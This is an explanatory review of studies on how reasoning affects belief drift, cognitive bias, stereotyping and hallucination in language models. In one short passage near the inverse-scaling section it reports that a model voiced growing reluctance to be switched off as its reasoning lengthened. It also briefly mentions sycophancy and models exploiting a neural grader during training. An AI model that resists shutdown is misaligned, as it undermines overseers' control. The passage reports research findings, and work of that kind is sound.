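Researchers can measure calibration only on questions with known answers, so they can't measure it on matters of opinion or on forecasts of events that haven't happened yet. On these questions, they can still check whether a model changes its beliefs sensibly as it reasons. The concern is belief entrenchment, a systematic tendency for beliefs to move further in the direction they already lean.

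### Why a belief shouldn't predict its own change

Suppose you think an event is 70% likely, but expect that another hour of thought will leave you at 80%. Then you already have a reason to be at 80% now. A rational reasoner's present belief should therefore not predict the direction of its next change. This is called the martingale property:

E[later belief | present belief = *p*] = *p*

Beliefs can still move a long way, as long as the expected change is zero. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives the example of someone waiting to see whether two fair coins both land heads. Their belief starts at 25%. After the first toss, it is either 50% or 0% with equal probability, so the average is still 25%.

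A single case can't show much about bias, because someone whose belief rises from 70% to 90% may have seen good evidence. Over many questions, the rises and falls should cancel out. Augenblick and Rabin used this to test more than 3,000 people who forecast geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their gain in certainty justified, which means they tended to swing back towards 50% rather than become entrenched.

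### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a test for language models. They estimate a model's belief after each step of its reasoning, as a probability that the answer is "yes", and fit a straight line across many questions:

change in belief = *M* × present belief + constant + error

The slope *M* is the Martingale Score, which should be zero for a rational reasoner. A positive score means high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, so beliefs spread apart, while a negative score means beliefs move closer together.

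Suppose the score is 0.1 per step and the line crosses zero at a belief of 0.5. A belief that starts at 0.70 is 0.20 above that point, and each step increases that distance by 10%. After five steps the distance is 0.20 × 1.1⁵ ≈ 0.32, so the belief has risen to about 0.82 with no new evidence. A belief that starts at 0.30 would fall to about 0.18 over the same five steps.

If the line crossed zero at 0.2 instead, a belief of 0.30 would rise, moving against its initial leaning, but the score would still be 0.1. The score detects a predictable spread in beliefs, which is entrenchment only if the crossing point is near 0.5. The main results in He et al. give the slope but not the constant, which is needed to find the crossing point.

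### Six models and three kinds of question

The questions came from forecasting sites, r/ChangeMyView (a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite counterarguments), and submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. For each submission, the model read the abstract and the reviewers' arguments, then decided whether to accept the paper.

He and colleagues ran each of six models with no system prompt, with a prompt to think critically and doubt its prior opinion, and with a prompt to argue only for its existing belief. GPT-4o then acted as a judge and assigned a belief to each reasoning step. These are the scores per step for chain-of-thought reasoning without a system prompt:

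| | Forecasts | r/ChangeMyView | Paper reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |

Across all three prompts, 51 of the 54 chain-of-thought scores were positive, 48 of them significantly. Scores were highest on the value-laden questions from r/ChangeMyView, averaging 0.103, compared with 0.037 on forecasts. He et al. report an average of 0.086 for paper reviews, but this matches their table only if the minus signs are ignored. The average with the signs included is 0.057.

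All three negative scores came from paper reviews under the prompt to argue only for the existing belief, which should have produced the most entrenchment. This may be because the models argued for the same verdict on most papers. If every belief moves towards "accept", those that started low rise the most and the slope is negative, however one-sided the reasoning is.

Asking for critical thinking made little difference on average, with a mean score of 0.072 compared with 0.075 without a system prompt. On forecasts, it lowered the score for three models and slightly raised it for the other three.

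He and colleagues also had two copies of a model debate each question, and concluded from a pooled analysis that debate reduces entrenchment. The forecasts fit this conclusion, with debate scores averaging slightly below zero. In paper reviews, however, debate scores averaged 0.143, well above those for chain of thought. A turn in a debate may contain more argument than a single reasoning step, so the two kinds of score aren't directly comparable.

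### The link to worse forecasts

Researchers can grade a forecast with the Brier score once the outcome is known. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while always answering 50% scores 0.25. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a report from Anthropic's fellowship programme, gives scores of 0.15 for a human crowd and 0.20 to 0.27 for the models tested.

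If a forecaster says *p* and such events really happen with probability *q*, the expected score is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The second part doesn't depend on the forecast, so the best strategy is to report the true probability.

He and colleagues found that set-ups with larger Martingale Scores tended to have worse Brier scores. With chain-of-thought forecasting, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 to one slightly worse. They describe the relationship as causal, but their evidence is a correlation across combinations of model, prompt and method. Although they adjusted for these factors, something else about a set-up could cause both drift and poor forecasts.

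Drift away from 50% isn't always harmful either. For the belief that moved from 70% to 82%, the expected Brier score worsens from 0.29 to 0.35 if such events happen half the time. If they happen 82% of the time, it improves from 0.162 to 0.148 because the first belief was too cautious. The drift was predictable in both cases, so the Martingale Score doesn't distinguish between them. In He et al.'s data, reasoning moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average, even though most Martingale Scores were positive.

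For paper reviews, they acknowledge that they didn't show a link between the score and accuracy. They suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy to measure accuracy against. This is plausible, but it means the score has been checked against outcomes only in forecasting. No such check is possible on r/ChangeMyView, where scores were highest.

### Other explanations for a positive score

A model might hold the same belief throughout and only reveal it gradually. Suppose its real belief is 90% from the start, but its text suggests 60%, then 70%, 80% and 90%. On another question its real belief is 10%, and its text suggests 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Fitting the line to these figures gives a score of 0.43, although neither belief changed. This is realistic, because Boppana and colleagues found that probes could often identify a model's answer well before its text revealed it.

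Another problem is that the judge, GPT-4o, is instructed to give its own estimate as an independent observer, including an initial belief before the first step. For five of the six models, the "starting belief" therefore comes from a different model. GPT-4o's estimates correlated well with those of three other judge models (0.75 to 0.78) and two people (0.72 and 0.88). This shows that readers interpret the text similarly, but not that the text matches what the tested model believed.

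GPT-4o also received all the steps at once, so its input included the conclusion even though the prompt told it to base each estimate only on the text up to that point. If the conclusion influenced the earlier estimates, they would predict the later changes and raise the score. A rough calculation suggests that this could matter. Suppose beliefs vary across questions with a standard deviation of 0.2, and each step changes them at random with a standard deviation of 0.1. If every estimate is a mix of 90% the correct value and 10% the final one, a rational reasoner gets a score of about 0.02. That is over half the average for forecasts, but only a fifth of the average for r/ChangeMyView. Showing GPT-4o one step at a time would remove the problem.

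Random errors by the judge work in the other direction. An estimate that is too high by chance will usually be followed by a lower one, which looks like a belief drawing back. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, calculated the size of this effect. If the errors have variance σ², a perfectly rational reasoner gets a score of

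−σ² ÷ (variance of true beliefs + σ²)

With a standard deviation of 0.2 for the true beliefs and 0.05 for the errors, that comes to −0.06. Akke and colleagues correct for it by using the belief from one step earlier, whose error is independent of the later ones:

corrected score = Cov(change, previous belief) ÷ Cov(present belief, previous belief)

In a simulation of a rational reasoner, the original formula gave −0.035 and the corrected one gave 0.002. Independent errors therefore can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found, and the real drift may be larger than they measured. The correction doesn't help if errors carry over from one step to the next, as they might when a judge fills in a whole trace at once.

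A violation of the martingale property does not necessarily mean that a reasoner has departed from Bayes' rule. *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2021) concludes that the property has to hold only if reasoners are right about how their evidence arises. Otherwise, when there are finitely many possibilities and the reasoner has ruled none out, any pattern of changes in belief is consistent with Bayes' rule. He et al. cite this paper when they call the property the defining characteristic of Bayesian rationality, which is a broader claim than Molavi's.

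For example, a model might mostly write arguments for the side it already favours, then treat each one as independent evidence. Its belief could drift further towards that side even if it weighed every argument correctly, which would make its reasoning unreliable. A prompt to weigh arguments more carefully wouldn't necessarily stop the model from mistaking its own text for evidence.

### Reasoning models and longer traces

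DeepSeek-R1, the only one of the six models trained to produce long traces, scored lower than DeepSeek-V3 in all three domains without a system prompt. In the pooled analysis by He and colleagues, R1 also showed significantly less entrenchment than the other models, and its changes of belief were more likely to be towards the truth.

These scores measure drift per step, so the total drift over a trace also depends on the number of steps. On r/ChangeMyView, R1 scored 0.050 and V3 scored 0.116. If V3 took five steps, its distance from the crossing point would grow by a factor of 1.116⁵ ≈ 1.73. If R1 took twelve, its distance would grow slightly more, by a factor of 1.05¹² ≈ 1.80, despite its lower score. He et al. say they didn't systematically study models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, and they didn't vary the reasoning budget. Their results are evidence that beliefs drift during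 reasoning, but they don't show whether a larger budget increases the drift.

*DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark with answer keys, gives some evidence that reasoning can help. It tests whether models revise their conclusions when they receive conflicting information. Confirmation bias was significant in 17 of 19 model-task combinations, but turning on extended thinking suppressed it in Qwen3-32B.

### When new evidence arrives

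The models studied by He and colleagues reasoned without gathering new information. Akke and colleagues instead had five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose chemistry and biology experiments in batches and see the results of each batch before choosing the next. A judge read the trace from each round separately and estimated how likely the model thought each option, such as a particular solvent, was to belong to the best combination. The researchers also inferred each model's beliefs from the experiments it chose.

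The corrected scores were negative at every step, so the models overreacted to new data. Their beliefs moved about three times as much after the first results as in later rounds. The overreaction persisted when the researchers replaced the chemical names with neutral labels or disguised the task completely, so it didn't depend on the models' knowledge of the subject. Beliefs inferred from the models' choices showed the same overreaction, so the wording of the traces is unlikely to have caused it.

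Akke and colleagues see this as complementing the earlier findings, with models holding more firmly to their starting belief when they have only their own reasoning and overreacting when they receive data. The two studies also used different models, tasks and judging methods, so this explanation still needs a direct test. Overreaction also appears in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026), where Qwen3-32B predicted the next values of a series over 40 rounds and gave too much weight to the latest value in all six versions of the task.

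Models that search for evidence can also abandon a confident first guess. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracked two trained forecasting agents as they did research. Their forecasts generally improved between the first recorded belief and the last, though greater confidence didn't always mean a better forecast. One agent had to predict whether a character would say "Leprechaun" in a television episode. It first put the probability at 4% because the word is uncommon, but had raised it to 95% by the end of its research, and the character did say the word.

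### Training against drift

He et al. suggest using the Martingale Score as a training objective. It would be a poor objective by itself, because a model that never updates its beliefs scores exactly zero.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, trained models directly on the martingale property, without using the score. They had models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly while seeing their earlier answers, and read the probability of each option from the network, so no judge was needed. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Fine-tuning with a penalty on drift reduced it without lowering accuracy. These models gave answers with no reasoning between them, so the result may not carry over to long reasoning traces.

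Reducing one kind of bias may also do little for accuracy. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* used the Martingale Score as one of several measures of how well models seek the truth. Training models on one measure had no benefit or made them worse on another about half the time, and none of this training improved forecasting accuracy. Rewarding good Brier scores directly did improve forecasts, making the probabilities better calibrated and better at separating likely events from unlikely ones, but that method needs questions whose outcomes are already known.

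## Cognitive and social biases under longer reasoning

He and colleagues measured bias by how a model's belief changes during a trace. Psychologists more often give people two versions of a question that differ only in a detail that shouldn't matter, then check whether the answers differ. Dual-process theory attributes many of the biases they find to fast, intuitive judgement, which slow, deliberate thinking can override. If a reasoning trace works like slow thinking, models that reason for longer should be less biased. Kraishan (2026) tested that prediction in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*.

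### Testing six biases

Anchoring is one of the six biases in the study. People's estimates move towards a number they have just seen, even when the number is irrelevant. Kraishan took the test questions from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), which has 30,000 tests of 30 biases, all set in management scenarios. In one of the anchoring tests, the model plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company who has to allocate a budget for promoting a new service on social media, choosing from eleven options between 0% and 100%. The control version contains only the question of how much to allocate. The other version begins with the question of whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. Nothing in the scenario supports that number, so it shouldn't affect the choice.

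Kraishan scores each pair of versions like this:

bias score = *k* × (average option with the manipulation − average option without it) ÷ (number of options − 1)

The constant *k* is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction people usually show. If a model's answers average 40% in the control and 60% after the anchor, it has moved two steps out of a possible ten, for a score of 0.2. The absolute value of the score shows how strongly the irrelevant detail affects the model in either direction.

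Before running any model, Kraishan fixed a set of 30 vignettes, five for each bias. The seven models came from four families, and each reasoning model had a counterpart that answered without reasoning. For GPT-5.1, the counterpart was the same model with reasoning off. The study sampled each version ten times at each setting, which took 12,350 calls.

All the calls went through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to different providers. Kraishan requested limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens, and recorded how many tokens the models actually used, shown here as averages per call:

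| Requested limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (thinking version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Claude stayed within its reasoning-token limits but never came near the larger ones. GPT-5.1 accepts only effort levels, and converting the token limits to those levels made three of them effectively the same setting. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoned even when the limit was zero, and 79% of R1's calls and 52% of Qwen3's exceeded the 1,024-token limit. Kraishan therefore excluded the zero-limit runs for R1 and Qwen3 and analysed the tokens used instead of the limits requested.

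### No reliable change in bias

In all four families, the average size of the bias was slightly larger in the reasoning models than in their counterparts, by 0.031 overall, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% CI −0.010 to +0.074, *p* = .157). The largest reduction in that interval, 0.010, is a tenth of one step on an eleven-option scale, so any reduction in bias on these questions is probably too small to be useful.

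No model became reliably less biased as it used more tokens. Claude Haiku 4.5 provides the best test because its reasoning ranged from zero to about 800 tokens while the network stayed the same. The size of its bias barely changed. GPT-5.1's bias rose slightly in one analysis (*p* = .018) but not reliably in another (*p* = .184). The length of GPT-5.1's reasoning hardly varied once reasoning was turned on, so both analyses mostly compare reasoning with no reasoning.

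The direction of the bias differed from one kind to another:

| Bias | Typical pattern in people | Average score | Corrected *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Estimates move towards a number seen earlier | +0.163 | .037 |
| Framing | Choices depend on whether an outcome sounds like a gain or a loss | −0.336 | .010 |
| Loss aversion | Losses count for more than equal gains | −0.586 | .256 |
| Confirmation | People favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.139 | .227 |
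| Escalation of commitment | People persist with a failing plan because they have invested in it | −0.070 | .197 |
| Availability | Events seem likelier when examples come easily to mind | −0.035 | .256 |

Only anchoring ran in the human direction. The framing score was reliably negative. Loss aversion, confirmation and escalation had negative averages in all seven models, but with five questions each, the results could depend on which questions Kraishan drew. Kraishan suggests that training on human preferences may have made models overcorrect for these biases. By contrast, an earlier paper, *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025), tested 45 models for eight biases and found answers consistent with the human bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases.

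The negative signs may also come from the scoring. Malberg and colleagues measure each answer's distance from a reference point, then subtract the distance with the manipulation from the distance without it. If the reference point is zero, this gives the control answer minus the manipulated one, the reverse of Kraishan's order, but if it is an anchor above both answers, the two formulas agree in sign. If Kraishan kept the benchmark's values of *k* while reversing the subtraction, human-like framing would get a negative score and anchoring would still get a positive one. That would match the table, though only the study's code could confirm it. Kraishan describes positive scores as human-like throughout. Such an error would not affect the main comparisons, which use only the size of the bias.

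Kraishan also tested whether telling models to restate every number in the prompt before answering would reduce anchoring. It did so on all five questions and in five of the seven models, but only by 0.015 on average, which is about a tenth of the anchoring effect, or roughly 1.5 percentage points in the budget example. The result narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = .057). With only five questions, some tests cannot reach significance at all, because an instruction with no effect would still move all five the same way 1 time in 16, or about 6% of the time.

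These results suggest that reasoning doesn't cure the six biases, but they don't show that it makes them worse. Claude and GPT-5.1 reasoned only briefly, and no model averaged more than about 3,400 tokens on any question. R1 and Qwen3 reasoned for longer, but they were compared with different models, so other differences between the models could have hidden a benefit or harm from reasoning.

### Tasks on which more reasoning lowers accuracy

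Most of Kraishan's vignettes ask for a judgement with no single right answer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks with known answers to look for cases where accuracy falls as reasoning increases, known as inverse scaling. They tested nine models in two set-ups. In the controlled set-up, they asked for different amounts of reasoning. In the natural set-up, they did not specify an amount, sampled five responses to each question, and compared the shortest with the longest.

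The simplest task begins with a sentence such as "You have an apple and an orange" and ends by asking how many fruits there are, which is always two. Between them, the researchers inserted one to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, or pieces of Python code. When the distractions were mathematical, the models were almost always right with little or no reasoning, but Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. With code as the distraction, its accuracy fell to around 80%. In its reasoning traces, the model repeatedly returned to the irrelevant details, even after considering the simple answer.

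OpenAI's o3 was much less distractible, and with code in the prompt, larger budgets even improved its accuracy. But it had trouble with trivial questions that resembled famous puzzles. One question, based on the birthday paradox, mentions a room of people with a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are (one). In the controlled set-up, o3 did better when the prompt contained more distractions, probably because they made the puzzle harder to recognise, so it was less likely to apply a memorised solution.

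Another task, in which models predicted students' grades from details such as hours of study, sleep and stress level, comes closer to bias in the psychological sense. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades. Claude Opus 4 relied heavily on study time when it answered without reasoning, but with more reasoning its predictions followed sleep and stress more closely and became less accurate. Both factors sound plausible, so a long trace can easily include arguments for them. Including examples of other students and their grades in the prompt largely solved the problem, because the model could compare each new student with similar ones.

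But results on the grades task varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also got worse with larger budgets, while Qwen3-32B improved and several others showed no clear trend. Accuracy on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks stayed high as the models reasoned for longer. The researchers designed their tasks to expose failures, so the results show that longer reasoning can do harm, but they don't measure how often this happens.

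Some of the largest declines in accuracy appeared only when the models chose their own reasoning length. With five mathematical distractions, DeepSeek-R1 was right about 70% of the time in its shortest responses and 30% in its longest, but Gema and colleagues did not see this drop when they set the reasoning budget. Question difficulty can't explain the drop, because the comparison is between responses to the same question. However, the longer responses may be the ones that started with flawed reasoning, a possibility that *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes. Claude Opus 4's decline on the counting task is better evidence that reasoning itself does harm, because it also appeared when the budget was set.

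Logic puzzles showed a similar split. All three models that Gema and colleagues describe in detail did worse when their natural reasoning traces were longer. In these traces, the models often tried every arrangement and second-guessed sound deductions. As the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 for more reasoning, its accuracy rose, fell and then recovered.

They also asked models how they would feel about being switched off. As reasoning increased, the share of responses that accepted it fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 72% to 76% for o3, and stayed at 71–72% for R1. With more reasoning, Claude wrote more about a reluctance to stop, though it often questioned whether this reluctance was real. The researchers chose this question for closer analysis because its trend was clear, while most of the other safety questions showed flat or noisy trends.

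*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) later found inverse scaling with other kinds of distraction. The study added random documents, unrelated chat histories or misleading passages to questions from 11 datasets. With these distractions present, accuracy fell as traces grew longer. The models' attention to the distracting text was particularly high in incorrect responses.

*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes earlier work, including Gema and colleagues' study, for using older models and overlooking differences between them. It argues that some models can sustain long traces and benefit from them on hard problems, while others do better with short traces at any difficulty. The criticism about age is stronger now because developers have since replaced all the models Gema and colleagues tested. The criticism about differences is less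 fair to them, because they reported separate failures for Claude and OpenAI models.

### When the user has an opinion

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, could also make a model spend a long trace defending whatever the user believes. The evidence on this is only indirect. Young's tests show that users' suggestions can change a model's answer, but not whether longer reasoning adds to the effect. In Lu and colleagues' audit, the traces that corrected every planted error were slightly longer than those that failed, the opposite of what we would expect if longer reasoning made the model more deferential. Neither study varied the reasoning budget while a user held to an opinion, so the question remains open.

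### Stereotypes in the trace

Before reasoning models existed, Shaikh and colleagues (2022) found that adding "Let's think step by step" to prompts made language models more likely to give stereotyped or harmful answers. In *Does Reasoning Introduce Bias?*, Wu, Nian and colleagues (2025) examined the reasoning traces of newer models using BBQ, a benchmark of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about age, religion, disability and other characteristics.

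Half of BBQ's questions are ambiguous because they leave out the information needed to answer them. In one, a Muslim person and a Mormon person both fled shortly before a bomb exploded, and the model must say who probably planted it. The right answer is "Not enough info". Unambiguous questions include the missing evidence, such as police finding the detonator in the Mormon person's car, and the model should follow that evidence even if it contradicts a stereotype.

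On the bomb question, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B correctly began by stating that fleeing did not indicate either person's motives. It then wrote "Wait", turned to the beliefs of each group, associated some Muslim communities with terrorism and answered "Muslim person". As when models re-checked false facts, it had no new evidence when it returned to the question, so it drew on associations from training.

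Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the bias in each reasoning step from 0 to 4. On questions about age, traces that ended in wrong answers contained more severe bias, and the bias often grew after the first few steps. But GPT-4o's instructions included the correct answer. On an ambiguous question, any reasoning in favor of either person is also reasoning against the correct answer, so GPT-4o may have rated some steps as biased partly because they were wrong. The researchers did not compare its ratings with human ones.

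Some wrong answers had nothing to do with stereotypes. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B made many errors on unambiguous age questions because it misread phrases such as "Who did not forget about the meeting?" and then reasoned correctly from the misreading. *BiasTrace* (2026) also distinguishes errors from stereotyping across BBQ as a whole, since a model that wrongly chooses "unknown" has failed to use the evidence but hasn't given a stereotyped answer.

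### Removing the biased steps

Wu and colleagues then tested whether the stereotyped steps affected the answer. They took traces that had led DeepSeek's reasoning models to wrong answers and gave them to ordinary chat models, either complete or without the steps that GPT-4o had rated as biased. The table shows how often the chat models then answered correctly:

| Chat model and its answer without a trace | With the full trace | With biased steps removed |
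|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, right | 5.0% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, wrong | 2.3% | 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, right | 16.0% | 87.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, wrong | 1.7% | 54.0% |

Reading DeepSeek's full reasoning reduced Llama's accuracy to 5% on questions it had answered correctly by itself. Removing the biased steps helped considerably, but Llama still answered 43% of these questions incorrectly, so the remaining steps also misled it.

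The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of stereotypes. The steps that GPT-4o marked as biased often argue for the wrong answer, so deleting them removes the argument as well as the stereotype. A useful comparison would delete the same number of unbiased steps that support the wrong answer.

### Do reasoning models stereotype more?

Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models often amplify stereotypes on ambiguous questions. Their overall figures suggest otherwise. They score bias by the share of answers that go against the stereotype, counting only answers that name one of the two people. On ambiguous questions, all such answers are wrong. If no errors came from unreadable responses, we can estimate how often a model gave a stereotyped answer:

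stereotyped answers = (1 − accuracy) × (1 − share that go against the stereotype)

Llama-3.1-8B gave stereotyped wrong answers to about 8% of ambiguous questions (an error rate of 0.18 × a stereotyped share of 0.44). The reasoning model derived from it did so on about 5% (0.10 × 0.49). A slightly larger share of its errors were stereotyped, but it made far fewer errors. Between Qwen2.5-32B and its reasoning version, the rate of stereotyped answers fell from about 4.6% to 2.5%.

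*Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) reports less favourable results for reasoning models on the same benchmark:

| Chat model → reasoning model | Accuracy, ambiguous | Accuracy, unambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 92.9% → 84.3% | 83.6% → 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 80.0% → 78.9% | 87.7% → 90.5% |
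| Qwen2.5-32B → R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.7% → 91.7% | 89.7% → 95.4% |

All three reasoning models did better on unambiguous questions but worse on ambiguous ones, where their answers were also more stereotyped. This was clearest in the 32-billion-parameter pair, where the bias score rose from 1.0 to 5.2. Wu and colleagues also tested the Llama pair and the larger Qwen pair, but found gains on both kinds of question. Accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 82% to 90% for the Llama pair and from 93% to 95% for the Qwen pair.

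Differences in prompting could explain the conflict, but it isn't obvious how. Wu and colleagues told the chat models, but not the DeepSeek models, to check whether each question was ambiguous. This should have favoured the chat models, yet the reasoning models did better.

In both studies, the reasoning models made better use of evidence when a question supplied it. Their results differ on whether the models recognise when evidence is missing. The lower accuracy on ambiguous questions would fit Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that reasoning models abstain less on unanswerable questions, since choosing "Not enough info" is a form of abstention. A model that answers when it should abstain has to choose between two people on some basis, which can be a stereotype. According to *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation*, biased traces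 either repeat a stereotype as the main justification or invent details to support it.

Misleading text in the prompt can affect accuracy far more than the choice between a chat model and a reasoning model. When Lee and colleagues added misleading passages to BBQ questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 94% to 60.5% and DeepSeek-R1's from 93% to 33.7%. Random documents lowered accuracy only to 90% and 87%, respectively. They call the large drops misalignment, but DeepSeek-R1's 33.7% is close to the score expected from guessing among three options. Without knowing how many of the wrong answers followed a stereotype, we can't tell whether the passages made the models' answers more biased or just less accurate.

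### Reasoning can also reduce stereotyping

Some tests measure associations that a model may not express openly. The Implicit Association Test, designed for people, measures how readily someone pairs a social group with an attribute, such as women with family or men with careers. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) gave models a similar task on 15 stereotype topics. Turning on reasoning significantly reduced bias in some groups of models.

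Reasoning did not reduce associations unrelated to social groups. If deliberation weakened automatic associations in general, as dual-process theory suggests, it should have reduced these as well as the social ones. More likely, reasoning gives a model time to recognise a sensitive topic and apply the caution it learned in safety training. Differences in that training could explain why only some models improved. The caution explanation would also fit Kraishan's results, because a question about a marketing budget doesn't look sensitive and so wouldn't trigger that caution.

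### Using changes of answer as a warning

Wu and colleagues also propose a remedy that doesn't need a judge to identify stereotypes. Their method, Answer Distribution as Bias Proxy, prompts the model for an answer after each step of its trace. If the answer never changes, the method accepts it. Otherwise, it prompts the model to choose between the last answer and the most common alternative, using the steps that led to each. In the bomb example, the model would choose between the early "Not enough info" and the later "Muslim person".

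The researchers tested the method on questions that DeepSeek's two reasoning models had answered wrongly. It corrected 38% to 60% of them, while removing the steps that GPT-4o had rated as biased corrected 24% to 44%. But because the test used only wrong answers, it didn't measure how many right answers the method would spoil. When a model starts with a stereotype and later corrects itself, its answer also changes, so the method would offer it the stereotype again. The method also can't help when a model holds the same wrong answer from the first step to the last.

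## How training makes the problem worse or better

In early 2025, two developers published results that seemed to point in opposite directions. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, reported that its new reasoning model answered 30.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 24.9% for the company's chat model, DeepSeek-V3. Three months later, OpenAI (2025) published a safety report on its reasoning model o3, which hallucinated more than its predecessor, o1:

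| | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| PersonQA (facts about people), right | 47% | 59% |
| PersonQA, hallucinated | 16% | 33% |
| SimpleQA, right | 47% | 49% |
| SimpleQA, hallucinated | 44% | 51% |

If these are shares of all questions, o1 left 37% of the PersonQA questions unanswered and o3 left 8%. For every 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones than o1. OpenAI also notes that o3 makes more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate, and says the cause needs more research.

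The two reports don't conflict. DeepSeek published only the share of right answers, which rose for o3 too. R1 may also have given more wrong answers than V3, but the published scores can't show whether it did. R1's gain didn't extend to a Chinese version of SimpleQA, where it scored 63.7%, down from V3's 68.0%. OpenAI's figures compare two reasoning models, o1 and o3, so they can't show what reasoning training does to a chat model.

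### Imitation and reward

Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of training, teaches the model to imitate written examples, each containing a question, a full trace and an answer. It raises the probability of each token in the example, given the text before it. When a stronger model wrote the examples, researchers call the process distillation. DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models this way, fine-tuning smaller models on 800,000 examples.

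Training a model to imitate examples can teach it to state facts it hasn't learned. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* cites a 2024 experiment in which fine-tuning on unfamiliar information first reduced hallucination and later increased it.

The second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model's own attempts. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone. The model made 16 attempts at each question and earned a reward for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer between the right tags. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning traces grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "check" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent.

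This reward doesn't depend on whether the steps in the trace are true. GRPO, the method DeepSeek used, gives every token in a response the same advantage. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, every token in those four gets +1.73 and every token in the other twelve gets −0.58. An invented fact in a successful trace therefore gets the same boost as the calculation that produced the answer. Over many attempts, training still discourages false steps that make a right answer less likely, because they turn up more often in the failures, but it doesn't discourage false steps that make no difference to the answer.

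DeepSeek chose not to grade the reasoning steps because it found that a model trained long enough against a neural network grader can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. When it later added a reward for helpfulness, it based that reward only on the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning.

R1 itself went through two rounds of imitation and two of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-AI gives the share of right answers after each:

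| Model | SimpleQA | Chinese SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | 30.3% | 66.4% |
| R1 after a small imitation stage | 17.8% | 58.8% |
| R1 after reinforcement learning | 28.2% | 64.2% |
| R1 after a second imitation stage | 24.9% | 66.9% |
| R1 after a second round of reinforcement learning | 30.1% | 63.7% |

On SimpleQA, both rounds of reinforcement learning raised the score and the second imitation stage lowered it. In Chinese, the second imitation stage raised the score and the final round of reinforcement learning lowered it. That round was the first to include rewards for helpfulness and safety, so the drop could reflect more refusals, more errors or both.

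### Which combinations of training help

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, tried to explain the R1 and o3 results by how developers train their models. They tested 12 reasoning models on SimpleQA and TriviaQA and compared each with a version that doesn't reason. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Training | Models | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
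|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| Imitation only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

They conclude that the full sequence reduces hallucination and that either stage alone increases it. However, they measured accuracy, which counts an abstention or an unfinished response as a failure, just like a false answer. They also used models released by others, so the models differ in training data and methods as well as in the number of stages.

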